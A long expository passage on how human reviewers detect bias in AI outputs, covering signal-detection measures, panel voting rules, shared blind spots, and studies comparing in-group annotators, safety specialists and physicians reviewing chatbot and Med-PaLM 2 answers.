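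The hiring audit by Gaebler and colleagues had a target difference of 0.1 points and random variation of about 0.5. Even a reviewer who knew exactly what score an applicant deserved would have a *d*′ of only 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 when judging one score. With a neutral threshold, that reviewer would flag 54% of biased scores and 46% of unbiased ones. Averaging *n* independent scores multiplies *d*′ by the square root of *n*, so with 100 scores *d*′ reaches 2 and the rates become 84% and 16%. For detecting pattern-level bias, collecting more data is therefore a higher priority than finding better reviewers.

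Detecting bias also achieves little if the reviewer cannot act on the finding. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list the power to change the system or its effects as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with adequate knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions.

### The need for known answers

Calculating *H* or *F* requires knowing which cases are biased, and many studies of prejudice do not allow the calculation. *A missed opportunity* (Merritt, 2026) discusses one study in which each therapist watched a single video containing either three racial slights or none, and another in which four of the five scenarios were biased. A participant who called everything biased would have looked highly perceptive in either study. Merritt recommends using 10 to 20 biased cases and the same number of unbiased ones.

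Twenty cases of each kind is still a small test for comparing individual reviewers. If Ana judged that many, her *d*′ of 1.37 would have a standard error of about 0.43. In a short test, a reviewer may also catch every biased case, which gives a hit rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95.

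Researchers must also decide how to determine the correct answers. Merritt describes three options: asking a representative sample of the public, asking only members of the targeted group, or classifying a behaviour as prejudiced if people with more prejudiced attitudes say they are more likely to engage in it. The choice can affect who appears skilled. If women's ratings determine which scenarios are sexist, for example, women will tend to agree with the answer key more often than men, and their higher *d*′ will partly reflect how the researchers made the key.

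The law is similarly uncertain. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a company that sells software for choosing interview candidates and sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own standard of fairness. They ask whether that standard would bind an employer's overseer. If the standard is unclear or changes, it is hard to prove that an overseer made a mistake.

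### An experiment with planted discrimination

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by planting the bias themselves. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) used a fictional company whose employees received three performance scores and deserved a raise if the average was above 3.5. Participants were not told this rule but learned it by predicting the company's decisions until they got 18 of 20 in a row right. They then reviewed 256 fairly close decisions, each with the employee's face, name and scores, and flagged those that seemed biased and needed further scrutiny.

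In the first of five studies, the company had denied raises to half of the women who deserved them and granted raises to half of the men who did not. The 247 participants had an average *d*′ of 1.66 and a *c* of 0.15, which corresponds to flagging about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones.

Participants flagged denials more readily than raises, whether or not the decision was fair. The difference in threshold was 0.52, enough for a typical participant to flag about 24% of fair denials but only 11% of fair raises. In a pooled analysis of all the bias-detection studies, harm had a much smaller effect on sensitivity (0.07). The lower threshold for denials may come largely from generosity about who deserves a raise, because other participants who made the pay decisions themselves also leaned towards granting raises. Jakob and colleagues had at first expected suspicion of discrimination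 to explain it.

Expectations about who suffers discrimination also shifted participants' threshold for flagging a decision. They were more willing to flag one when a woman had been denied a raise or a man had been granted one. In a second study, some participants instead saw a company that discriminated against men. They noticed the direction of the bias, and their extra willingness to flag the familiar pattern nearly disappeared but did not reverse. This matters for reviewing AI systems because some favour groups that reviewers expect to be disadvantaged.

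Men were slightly more sensitive than women, by 0.22 in the first study, and the gap persisted in a version about neutral job placements. Jakob and colleagues suspect the gap reflects a difference in who took part, since 39.5% of women abandoned the first study compared with 23.8% of men. The experiment is also a poor test of lived experience because it defined unjust decisions by a formula that everyone had learned, so knowing how discrimination feels or what form it takes at work would have helped little. All the participants analysed were White, so the studies provide no comparison between reviewers of different races.

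An AI assistant can also shift a reviewer's threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, a task unrelated to bias but with known answers. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered people's thresholds by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with them, without significantly changing sensitivity or overall accuracy. Tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect on the threshold. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift, but their participants were members of the public, so this may not hold for professionals.

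### Combining a panel's votes

Organisations often ask several people to review the same output and then need a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose five reviewers work independently, and each flags a subtly biased output with probability 0.2 and a clean one with probability 0.05. If a single flag is enough (any-vote), the panel catches 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the subtly biased outputs. If at least three reviewers must flag an output (majority-vote), the panel catches only 6% of them.

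| Rule | Biased outputs flagged (%) | Clean outputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20 | 5 |
| Any-vote | 67 | 23 |
| At least two of five | 26 | 2 |
| Majority-vote | 6 | 0.1 |

A majority vote catches this bias less often than a single reviewer does, because most reviewers miss it. Majority voting works well for obvious bias. If each reviewer had an 80% chance of seeing the problem, a majority would flag it 94% of the time.

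In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 biased ones, any-vote would flag about 34 of the biased outputs and 215 clean ones. Majority-vote would flag about three biased outputs and one clean one. Any-vote makes sense as a first screen if somebody has time to examine the flagged outputs, as the fictional company in Jakob and colleagues' experiment promised to do, but it would be a poor way to reach a final verdict. A study that reports how much bias a panel found also needs to report its voting rule, because the same five people can flag most of the biased outputs or very few, depending on the rule.

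### Shared blind spots

Reviewers are rarely independent. If they have similar backgrounds or received the same training, they may miss the same things. A beta-binomial model represents this by giving each biased output its own probability of detection, which applies to every reviewer, so some outputs are harder than others for all of them. The probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, so the average is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

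Setting *a* to 0.2 and *b* to 0.8 keeps the average at 0.2 and gives a correlation of 0.5. The probability that all five reviewers miss a biased output is then

(0.8 × 1.8 × 2.8 × 3.8 × 4.8) / (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5) = 0.61

Any-vote detection falls from 67% to 39%, although each reviewer is as good at detecting bias as before. Majority-vote detection rises from 6% to 18%, because reviewers who agree more often are more likely to form a majority. With a correlation of 1, the panel would do only as well as one reviewer under either rule.

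Adding reviewers helps much less when they share blind spots. If one flag is enough, twenty reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would catch 53% of biases, which is fewer than five independent reviewers would catch. Matching those five would take more than 120 correlated reviewers. However, if false flags are equally correlated, the false-flag rate of a five-person panel falls from 23% to 11%.

### Changing who is on the panel

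Reviewers may also differ in which biases they can spot. If members of one group spot a particular bias with probability 0.5 and everyone else spots it with probability 0.05, five reviewers from outside the group using any-vote would catch it 23% of the time. Replacing one of them with a member of the group raises this to 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.5, or 59%, and replacing a second raises it to 79%.

Majority voting can cancel almost all of that benefit. Under this rule, five outsiders would catch the bias 0.1% of the time, and four outsiders with one member would catch it 0.7% of the time. When the member notices the problem, usually nobody else does, so the member is outvoted. An organisation that recruits one person for a distinctive perspective and then decides by majority therefore becomes only slightly better at detecting this kind of bias.

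The gain under any-vote also depends on why the member detects more bias. If the member simply has a lower threshold and flags 25% of clean outputs, compared with 5% for the others, the panel's false-flag rate rises from 23% to 39%. In that case, an organisation could also have caught more bias by asking the original five to flag more readily. The probabilities here are invented, so finding out whether members of affected groups really are more sensitive would require real data.

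### The Hong–Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004) present a well-known mathematical argument for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a problem has a fixed set of possible solutions, each with a value, and solvers look for the single best one. A solver starts from some solution and improves it until stuck. In a group, another solver then continues from there, and the group stops only when nobody can improve the solution further.

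The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- Solvers never move to a worse solution.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the wider population could improve on it.
- One type of solver has the highest average performance when working alone.

Hong and Page then draw a large pool of solvers at random from this population, with repeated types allowed. They prove that, for a large enough pool and a suitable group size, a randomly chosen group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. As the pool grows, it contains more copies of the single best type, until the top performers are all copies of that type. These copies get stuck in the same places, which for a review panel corresponds to blind spots with a correlation of 1. Wherever they get stuck, a large random group almost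 certainly contains a solver who can continue.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls the argument fundamentally flawed and an example of the misuse of mathematics. Much of her objection is that the theorem's conclusion adds little to its assumptions. The theorem compares copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails, with a group large enough to include every ability the problem requires. Hong and Page also ran computer simulations. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates them and finds that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability.

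A defender can reply that the danger identified by the proof is still real. When the study came out, Page said that a group of the best solvers may be ineffective if they tend to think alike (University of Michigan, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, 2004). *Making the Difference*, Page's later defence of diversity in business, attributes the benefit to combining different problem-solving tools. That claim is about methods, which people of different races or sexes may share.

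The model also leaves out the hardest part of bias review, which is that reviewers may disagree about whether an output is biased at all. Its solvers all recognise a better solution when they see one, so they never vote down a useful contribution or raise a false alarm. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid panels of near-identical experts, but it doesn't predict whether a particular diverse panel will find more bias.

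### Estimating what everyone missed

A panel cannot tell from its list of problems how many it has missed. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate that number. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two reviewers search a system separately. The first finds 20 genuine problems and the second finds 15, with six on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 20, or 30%. If the second reviewer also found 30% of all the problems, the total is 15 / 0.3, or 50. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 6. Between them the reviewers found 29 different problems, so an estimated 21 remain.

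This estimate is rough because the reviewers found so few problems in common. An overlap of three would have doubled it to 100, and an overlap of nine would have reduced it to about 33. Reviewers have to work without seeing each other's lists, because copying increases the overlap. Somebody also has to remove false flags before calculating the estimate. Two people seldom make the same random mistake, so false flags lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

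Shared blind spots, by contrast, make the estimate too low. If the system contained another 50 problems that neither reviewer could recognise, neither list would change and the formula would still give 50. Similar reviewers also tend to find the same easy problems, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it was.

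## Reviewers from the groups a system affects

A panel gains most from a new member who recognises biases that the others miss. Researchers test whether people from affected groups do this by comparing in-group reviewers, who belong to the group an output is about, with out-group reviewers, who do not. For example, a Muslim who reads a chatbot's remarks about Muslims is an in-group reviewer.

### STAR

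Google DeepMind ran one such comparison on a working chatbot. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 US residents, of whom 225 acted as red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave. In January 2024 the red teamers held 8,360 conversations with the chatbot, averaging 16 turns each. They followed automatically generated instructions on which rule to make it break, how aggressively to try and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group defined by race, gender or both, such as Black women.

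A partly overlapping set of 286 people rated the resulting conversations. Two annotators judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their answers. Usually both belonged to the target group, but the researchers deliberately assigned some conversations to annotators outside it. Among the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, 59% had two in-group annotators, 24% had two out-group annotators, and 17% had one of each.

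In-group annotators judged that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases. The article's main text gives 30% for out-group annotators, but its tables give 39% and 38%. The tables' figures are more plausible, because out-group annotators flagged about 41% of conversations under each individual rule. The gap is therefore probably six or seven percentage points rather than fifteen.

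| Rule | Flagged by in-group (%) | Flagged by out-group (%) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50 | 41 | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44 | 41 | 0.37 |
| Both | 45 | 39 | 0.01 |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant when the rules are separate, and even that result may be less certain than it looks. The tests appear to treat every rating as independent, although each annotator could supply many, so a few unusually strict annotators could have produced part of the gap. The instructions also told annotators that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it, which may have encouraged them to find harm.

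The annotators' explanations suggest that the two groups looked for different things. In-group annotators more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Out-group annotators more often objected when the chatbot did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark, even if it had not agreed with it. They were also more likely to excuse a conversation because the chatbot had refused a request or added a disclaimer. The researchers drew these observations from reading a sample of explanations and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

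Weidinger and colleagues also expected people to be good at attacking their own group, since they would know the stereotypes that malicious users rely on, so they assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members. In-group attackers made the chatbot break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for out-group attackers, but they got it to break the assigned rule slightly less often (26% compared with 29%). Neither difference was significant. Getting a chatbot to break its rules may depend more on skill at manipulating it than on knowing the stereotypes.

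When two annotators' ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator from the same group read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. Most arbitrators partly agreed with each side. Many of the disputes were about what the rule meant, such as whether a story about two Asian girls overcoming prejudice "promotes" discrimination, or whether the chatbot is at fault when a user tricks it. Belonging to the group gives no obvious advantage on such questions. Weidinger and colleagues were impressed by the arbitrators' reasoning, but they did not test whether arbitration made the ratings more accurate.

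### Biased training photographs

STAR had no independent way to tell which conversations broke the rules. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, avoided this problem by planting bias in the training photographs themselves. They ran three online experiments with 769 people, using prototypes of a program that recognises emotions in faces. Participants examined photographs used to train the program and said whether it treated every racial group equally. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black, so a program could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In the second, the photographs underrepresented some races, for example by showing only White people.

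Most participants noticed no bias in the photographs. They began to suspect it when they saw the program misclassify Black people's expressions but not White people's. In Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Sundar said he was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". Each photograph looks ordinary on its own, so noticing the bias requires comparing the two sets.

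The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and White participants and five sets of photographs:

- happy White faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad White faces
- only White faces
- only Black faces
- faces with no link between race and emotion

Black participants saw more bias than White participants did, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They do not seem to have been more ready to suspect bias in general, since that should have raised their ratings for every set, including the balanced one. But they showed no comparable advantage when the unhappy faces were White, even though the data had the same flaw. The result suggests that people are more alert to unflattering portrayals of their own group, not that they are better at finding biased data in general.

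### Hate speech against many groups

Two larger studies cover more groups, and neither finds that in-group reviewers consistently flag more. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used a public collection of 39,565 social media posts, to which 8,472 annotators had given 135,556 labels. For each group, they took the posts aimed at it and compared the labels from its members with the labels that everyone else gave the same posts. They summarised the differences with two measures, intensity (*I*) and prevalence (*P*):

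*I* = (*M* − *L*) / (*M* + *L*)

*P* = (*M* + *L*) / *N*

Here *M* is the number of comparisons in which group members gave the more severe label, *L* is the number in which they gave the less severe one, and *N* is the total number of comparisons. Intensity shows which side is stricter when the two disagree, and prevalence shows how often they disagree.

Group members' labels differed significantly from outsiders' for 16 of 29 groups, with members flagging more hate in 10 and less in 6. The intensity of the difference was mostly within 0.25 of zero. At 0.25, group members give the more severe label in about 62 of every 100 disagreements. The differences were stronger for transgender people, older people and Mormons. Some groups had too few annotators for the study to detect a difference.

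Annotators outside the targeted group were sometimes more sensitive to hate. When men and other annotators disagreed about posts aimed at gay people, men usually gave the more severe label (*I* = 0.74). Of the 1,950 combinations of an annotator trait and a target trait, 900 showed significant differences, many of which had nothing to do with shared identity. For example, teenagers and young adults generally flagged less hate than others, and middle-aged and older people flagged more. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that younger people may be used to the way people talk online.

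In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took machine-generated statements about eight groups, added surrounding conversation to many of them, and recruited 828 Americans to rate the resulting 6,822 posts. For each post, three annotators from the group it mentioned (in-group) and three from outside it (out-group) rated how toxic the post would be to that group. In-group and out-group annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Out-group annotators gave lower toxicity ratings than in-group annotators for posts about Asian people, as a simple theory of lived experience would predict, but higher ratings for posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

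Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to prejudice against some groups and overestimate how much a post would hurt members of those groups. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since out-group annotators had to guess how other people would react, whereas STAR's annotators judged whether a chatbot had broken a rule. The studies also used different material. Together, they provide stronger support for the claim that in-group reviewers flag different things than for the claim that they flag more.

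### The DICES and DIVE safety ratings

Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item, too few to compare how several groups rate it. Google researchers collected far more for the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The more balanced of its two sets contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The team recruited 123 Americans from several racial and age groups, had each of them rate every conversation, and then removed 19 raters for careless work.

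Trust and safety specialists also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the specialists saw a problem and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in 4%. Majority voting probably explains part of why a diverse crowd flagged far fewer conversations than a handful of specialists did, since about a third of all individual ratings were "unsafe".

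*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a later dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. They rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

Average differences between the groups were small. When raters judged harm to themselves, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White one, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When raters judged harm to others, the probability fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for race.

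Rastogi and colleagues then simulated an ordinary safety review. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores and looked for images on which the two panels usually disagreed. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels would each flag between 24 and 28 that a panel of everyone else would pass. White panels would pass 17 that non-White panels would flag. The researchers had favoured images on which earlier reviewers disagreed, so an ordinary sample would probably contain fewer such cases.

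Broad categories also hid differences within them. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was close to 1 for the youngest raters as a whole but about 1.4 for young Black raters, a difference that an organisation would miss if it recruited by age alone.

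Reviewers trained in safety policy who had already rated the images missed many bias problems that the diverse raters reported. This seems to contradict DICES, where specialists flagged more than the crowd. However, the DIVE team used the higher of each rater's two harm scores before finding the most common answer, which makes the diverse pool look more concerned. The team also had no demographic data on the policy reviewers, so it could not tell whether their training or their backgrounds caused the difference.

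### Evidence that demographics matter little

Other researchers have looked for demographic differences and found almost none. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared men and women on four tasks: rating the emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of tweets and blog posts, and whether a writer was committed to a claim. In the sentiment task, men chose intermediate answers such as "somewhat positive" more often. Otherwise the answers did not differ significantly, and women agreed with other women no more than they agreed with men.

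None of these tasks involves judging prejudice. Biester and colleagues chose them mainly because the data were available, and they warn against generalising the result to other tasks or groups. The headline task had only three men and three women. There are only ten ways to divide six people into two equal groups, so a test that compares the real division with random ones has little power.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) chose a more relevant task in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, judging whether online comments were toxic. They trained models on 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people to predict how each person would rate new comments. The basic model learned a separate pattern for each annotator. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third did the same with randomly assigned groups. The real groups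 improved predictions no more than the random ones. For women, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 was 62.23 for the basic model, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups.

The study's title refers to the mistake of assuming that an average difference between groups applies to each member. For example, even if White annotators rate African American English as toxic more often on average, a particular White annotator may not. The result is a good reason not to choose a reviewer on identity alone. It is weaker evidence that identity has no effect, because the basic model had already learned from each person's earlier ratings and may have picked up any effect of group membership from them. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups, but they did not test this.

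Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that in ten sets of ratings, annotators' recorded traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their answers. The highest figure came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Differences between the texts explained up to about 70%. The same kind of analysis explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, so the method can detect strong effects.

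The more recent *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, also found a small effect. Annotators' political ideology had an association of 0.17 with their use of the hate speech label, where 1 is a perfect association. Republicans applied the label more often than other groups.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, show how a study can exaggerate the effect of identity. Once they accounted for some raters being stricter than others and some texts being worse than others, no single trait reliably predicted ratings in either of the two datasets they analysed in full. Earlier researchers had reported demographic differences in one of these datasets, which Maurer and colleagues suspect arose because the earlier analysis did not account for individual strictness. Giorgi and colleagues used the other dataset, so some of their 16 differences might also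 shrink under Maurer and colleagues' analysis.

### How a small average can hide large differences

These null results and the differences between reviewers in DIVE can both be correct. Suppose in-group and out-group reviewers each flag 20% of 950 outputs, but another 50 contain a coded insult that in-group reviewers flag 70% of the time and out-group reviewers 20%. Over all 1,000 outputs, in-group reviewers flag 22.5% and out-group reviewers flag 20%. If the two groups are the same size, membership explains less than 0.1% of the variation in answers across all the outputs, but about 25% on the 50 with the insult. A company could ignore group membership if it only wanted to know how strict its reviewers were overall, but it would need to take membership into account to find the coded insults.

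Hu and Collier's analysis could not detect this pattern because it assumed that each trait has the same effect on the rating of every text. Maurer and colleagues allowed effects to vary with the text and found some differences between people. In a set of 1,500 Reddit comments, hateful words raised the offensiveness ratings given by older annotators more than those given by younger ones. Such effects varied considerably between datasets, so a company cannot assume that an effect found in Reddit comments will hold for its own chatbot.

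Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the 1,000 outputs included another 50 that out-group reviewers flagged 70% of the time and in-group reviewers 20%, both groups would have the same overall flag rate. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) show in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that combining ratings from different comments can hide polarisation in this way. They developed a measure that examines each comment before combining the results. Across four datasets, including DICES, they found that gender and race consistently explained some of the polarisation, and that differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious people.

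However, some comments in two of the datasets stayed polarised no matter how the researchers divided the annotators. Those datasets had only about five ratings per comment, so the relevant group may have been missing. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliable results need up to 20 annotators per comment, several times what most projects use.

### Better detection or a lower threshold

If in-group reviewers flag more outputs, they may have greater sensitivity or only a lower threshold. STAR's results for hate speech fit both explanations. Suppose 450 of 1,000 conversations really broke the rule, and out-group annotators flagged 65% of those and 21% of the rest, or 41% overall. In-group annotators could reach 50% in either of two ways:

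| Explanation | Real violations flagged (%) | Other conversations flagged (%) | All conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater sensitivity | 85 | 21 | 50 |
| Lower threshold only | 75 | 30 | 50 |

Without an independent answer key, the researchers cannot tell which case applies.

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) had 857 American adults label 56 posts about eight groups. They analysed the labels with a model that testers normally use to estimate ability, but because they had no correct answers, they called the score a "tendency" to flag rather than an ability. For each extra point of competence that participants attributed to a group, on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hateful. An outsider's respect for a group can therefore affect how many posts about it that person flags.

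The pattern of disagreement between in-group and out-group reviewers is more informative than the totals. In STAR, in-group annotators seemed more concerned about indirect references and less concerned about a chatbot that failed to argue back. In ModelCitizens, the direction of the disagreement depended on the group. This suggests that the two kinds of reviewer respond to different evidence, since a lower threshold alone would make in-group reviewers flag more of everything. It doesn't show whose reading is more accurate.

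When in-group and out-group annotators disagree, Suvarna and colleagues treat the in-group labels as correct. They call a post "missed harm" if only in-group annotators found it toxic and "amplified harm" if only out-group annotators did. Scores based on these labels therefore cannot be evidence that in-group reviewers detect harm better. A fairer test would include both coded insults whose meaning historians or linguists have documented and harmless phrases that resemble them.

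### The right to judge

Weidinger and colleagues also say that affected communities arguably have a more legitimate claim to judge offence against them. On this view, an insult's harm lies partly in what it does to the people it targets, so they should have a say in whether it counts as harmful, even if they would do no better than others on a test with known answers.

This argument can also favour leaving a post up, for example when women find a post about women harmless but men find it toxic. This matters because removing too much can hurt the people a policy is supposed to protect, as when a moderation system flags a group's reclaimed slang as abuse.

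The main difficulty is that members of a group do not all agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, objects that comparing in-group with out-group annotators treats all people of colour as if they experienced hate in the same way. A company that asks one gay employee whether a slur is acceptable learns that employee's opinion, and another gay employee might disagree. Consulting several members reduces this problem, but the company still has to decide what to do when they disagree.

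The argument also applies better to some questions than to others. Belonging to a group gives a person standing to say whether a remark is demeaning, but not to decide a factual question. One STAR annotator defended the chatbot's statement that most Hispanic people identify as Roman Catholic by saying it was true, which should be checked against survey data. Membership also doesn't settle what a company meant by a word in its rules. If affected people have a right to help decide what counts as "promoting" hatred, the company needs to involve them when it writes the rule.

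## Domain experts as reviewers

Some questions about bias, such as whether a formula for kidney function is accurate for Black patients, call for professional knowledge. Domain experts mainly apply this knowledge by rating samples of a system's outputs, or by using the system at work and accepting or overruling each recommendation.

### Physicians and health equity experts

In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) compared reviewers of Med-PaLM 2, Google's language model for answering medical questions. The researchers, most of whom worked for Google, collected 17,099 ratings from 11 physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the public, whom they called consumers. Health equity experts work on unfair differences in health between groups. The nine in the study had backgrounds such as social work, epidemiology and family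 medicine, and five also had medical training.

The researchers first had to decide what raters should look for. They consulted a panel of nine specialists in fields such as law, housing and public education, tried out a draft on five physicians, and studied answers in which Med-PaLM 2 had gone wrong. They settled on six dimensions of bias:

- information that is inaccurate for some groups, such as a statement that young people are not at risk of joint conditions
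- omission of some groups' experiences, as in an answer about incontinence that covers only women who have given birth
- stereotyped language
- failure to mention causes outside a person's control, such as poor access to screening, when explaining why a group has worse health
- failure to challenge a biased premise in the question
- a risk of withholding information, resources or opportunities from some groups

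Raters applied this list in three tasks, each with its own rubric. In the independent task, they judged a single answer. In the pairwise task, they decided which of two answers to the same question was more biased. In the counterfactual task, they read the answers to two questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race or country, then judged whether the ideal answers should differ and whether the actual answers showed bias. The counterfactual task is a small version of a correspondence experiment and gives raters a comparison that the independent task lacks.

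The team also assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers, with 4,619 examples in all. Some questions have an offensive premise, while others are well-meant questions about health disparities in the United States or about tropical diseases. Equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of the answers to these questions, compared with 3.0% of the answers to ordinary health questions. Three raters from each expert group also judged every answer to a separate set of 100 provocative and 140 ordinary questions.

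Share of ratings that reported bias, in per cent:

| Material | Physicians | Equity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 7.8 | 22.0 |
| EquityMedQA, single answers | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Hand-written counterfactual pairs | 12.7 | 18.3 |

Only the gap on the mixed set is clearly larger than chance would produce, and even that gap depends on a few people. One physician rated 3,006 items and one equity expert rated 2,783, together about a third of all the ratings in the study. If either was unusually strict or lenient, their whole group's average would have moved.

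The similar totals for EquityMedQA also hide differences between the sets. For the largest set that people rated, the researchers had Med-PaLM 2 write variations on 121 questions whose answers at least one physician had already flagged. Physicians reported more bias in this set than equity experts, who reported about as much as they did for ordinary questions. A set built from what physicians notice may favour physicians. In the set about American health disparities, by contrast, equity experts more often reported inaccuracy and a lack of inclusiveness.

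Physicians and equity experts differed more sharply on the pairwise task, which asked whether Med-PaLM 2 or its predecessor, Med-PaLM, had given the more biased answer to an ordinary health question. Physicians called 96% of the pairs a tie, judging the newer model less biased in 2.9% and the older one in 1.1%. Equity experts judged the newer model less biased in 19.3% of pairs and the older one in 2.0%. Their extra choices mostly favoured one model, which suggests that they saw a difference most physicians missed and were not simply readier to pick a side. However, Pfohl and colleagues warn that raters may have confused bias with poor quality in general.

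Consumers, who rated only the mixed set, reported more bias than either group of experts. Younger consumers reported more bias than older ones, and Black consumers more than White ones, while men and women did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that consumers may have a wider range of perspectives, or may flag an answer as a precaution when they lack the expertise to judge it. The ratings cannot establish whether consumers are better at detecting bias or only more willing to report it.

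Any-vote, which counts an answer as biased if at least one rater flags it, raised the rates of bias and widened the gap between physicians and equity experts, while majority-vote reduced both. If three raters flagged answers independently at their group's average rate, the gap of 14 percentage points on the mixed set would become 31 points under any-vote and 11 points under majority-vote.

The wording of the task mattered too. Raters reported substantially more bias in Med-PaLM 2's answers than raters had in an earlier evaluation of the same model, which asked a single question about demographic bias among many about quality. Experts may overlook a problem they would recognise if the form mentioned it.

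### A false claim that most experts passed

These rates do not show which raters were right, because there was no agreed list of biased answers. The closest thing to one was a set of nine questions from an earlier study, in which four physicians tested whether chatbots repeat discredited beliefs about race and the body. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers to these questions.

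Med-PaLM 2 correctly rejected the premise of some questions, such as one about race and brain size, and the equity experts agreed that those answers contained no bias. But it repeated the misconception that skin thickness differs between Black and White patients, and only one of the five raters in each group flagged that answer. Most raters also saw no bias in answers that recommended race-adjusted formulas for kidney function, although the formulas now recommended leave race out.

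A majority vote would have missed the claim about skin, while treating a single rater's report as enough would have caught it in both groups. But outside the mixed set and a few smaller sets, each answer had only one rater from each group, so an error that one in five experts notices would usually have gone unreported.

Pfohl and colleagues mention fatigue and the breadth of the task as possible reasons for the misses. Raters typically spent little more than a minute on each item. Some of the experts may also have believed the claims. The four physicians had drawn partly on research into falsehoods that medical students and trainee doctors believe, so medical training does not reliably remove these ideas and may sometimes pass them on. A panel made up entirely of physicians could therefore share a blind spot on the very questions an organisation had recruited them to review.

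Med-PaLM 2 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have replaced it, so these rates of bias are a poor guide to current systems. The lesson about reviewers will probably stay relevant for longer, since a rater who believes a falsehood will also miss it in a newer model's answer.

### Activists and crowd workers

Laypeople also flagged more than experts in a study of hate speech. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016), feminist and anti-racist activists labeled 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, and crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, then labeled the same tweets. The activists found hate speech in about 15% of the tweets, while the crowd workers, by majority vote, found it in about 26%. The crowd workers also applied the racism label four times as often as the activists did. In DICES, by contrast, safety specialists flagged more conversations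 than the crowd, so expertise does not always raise or always lower the threshold for flagging.

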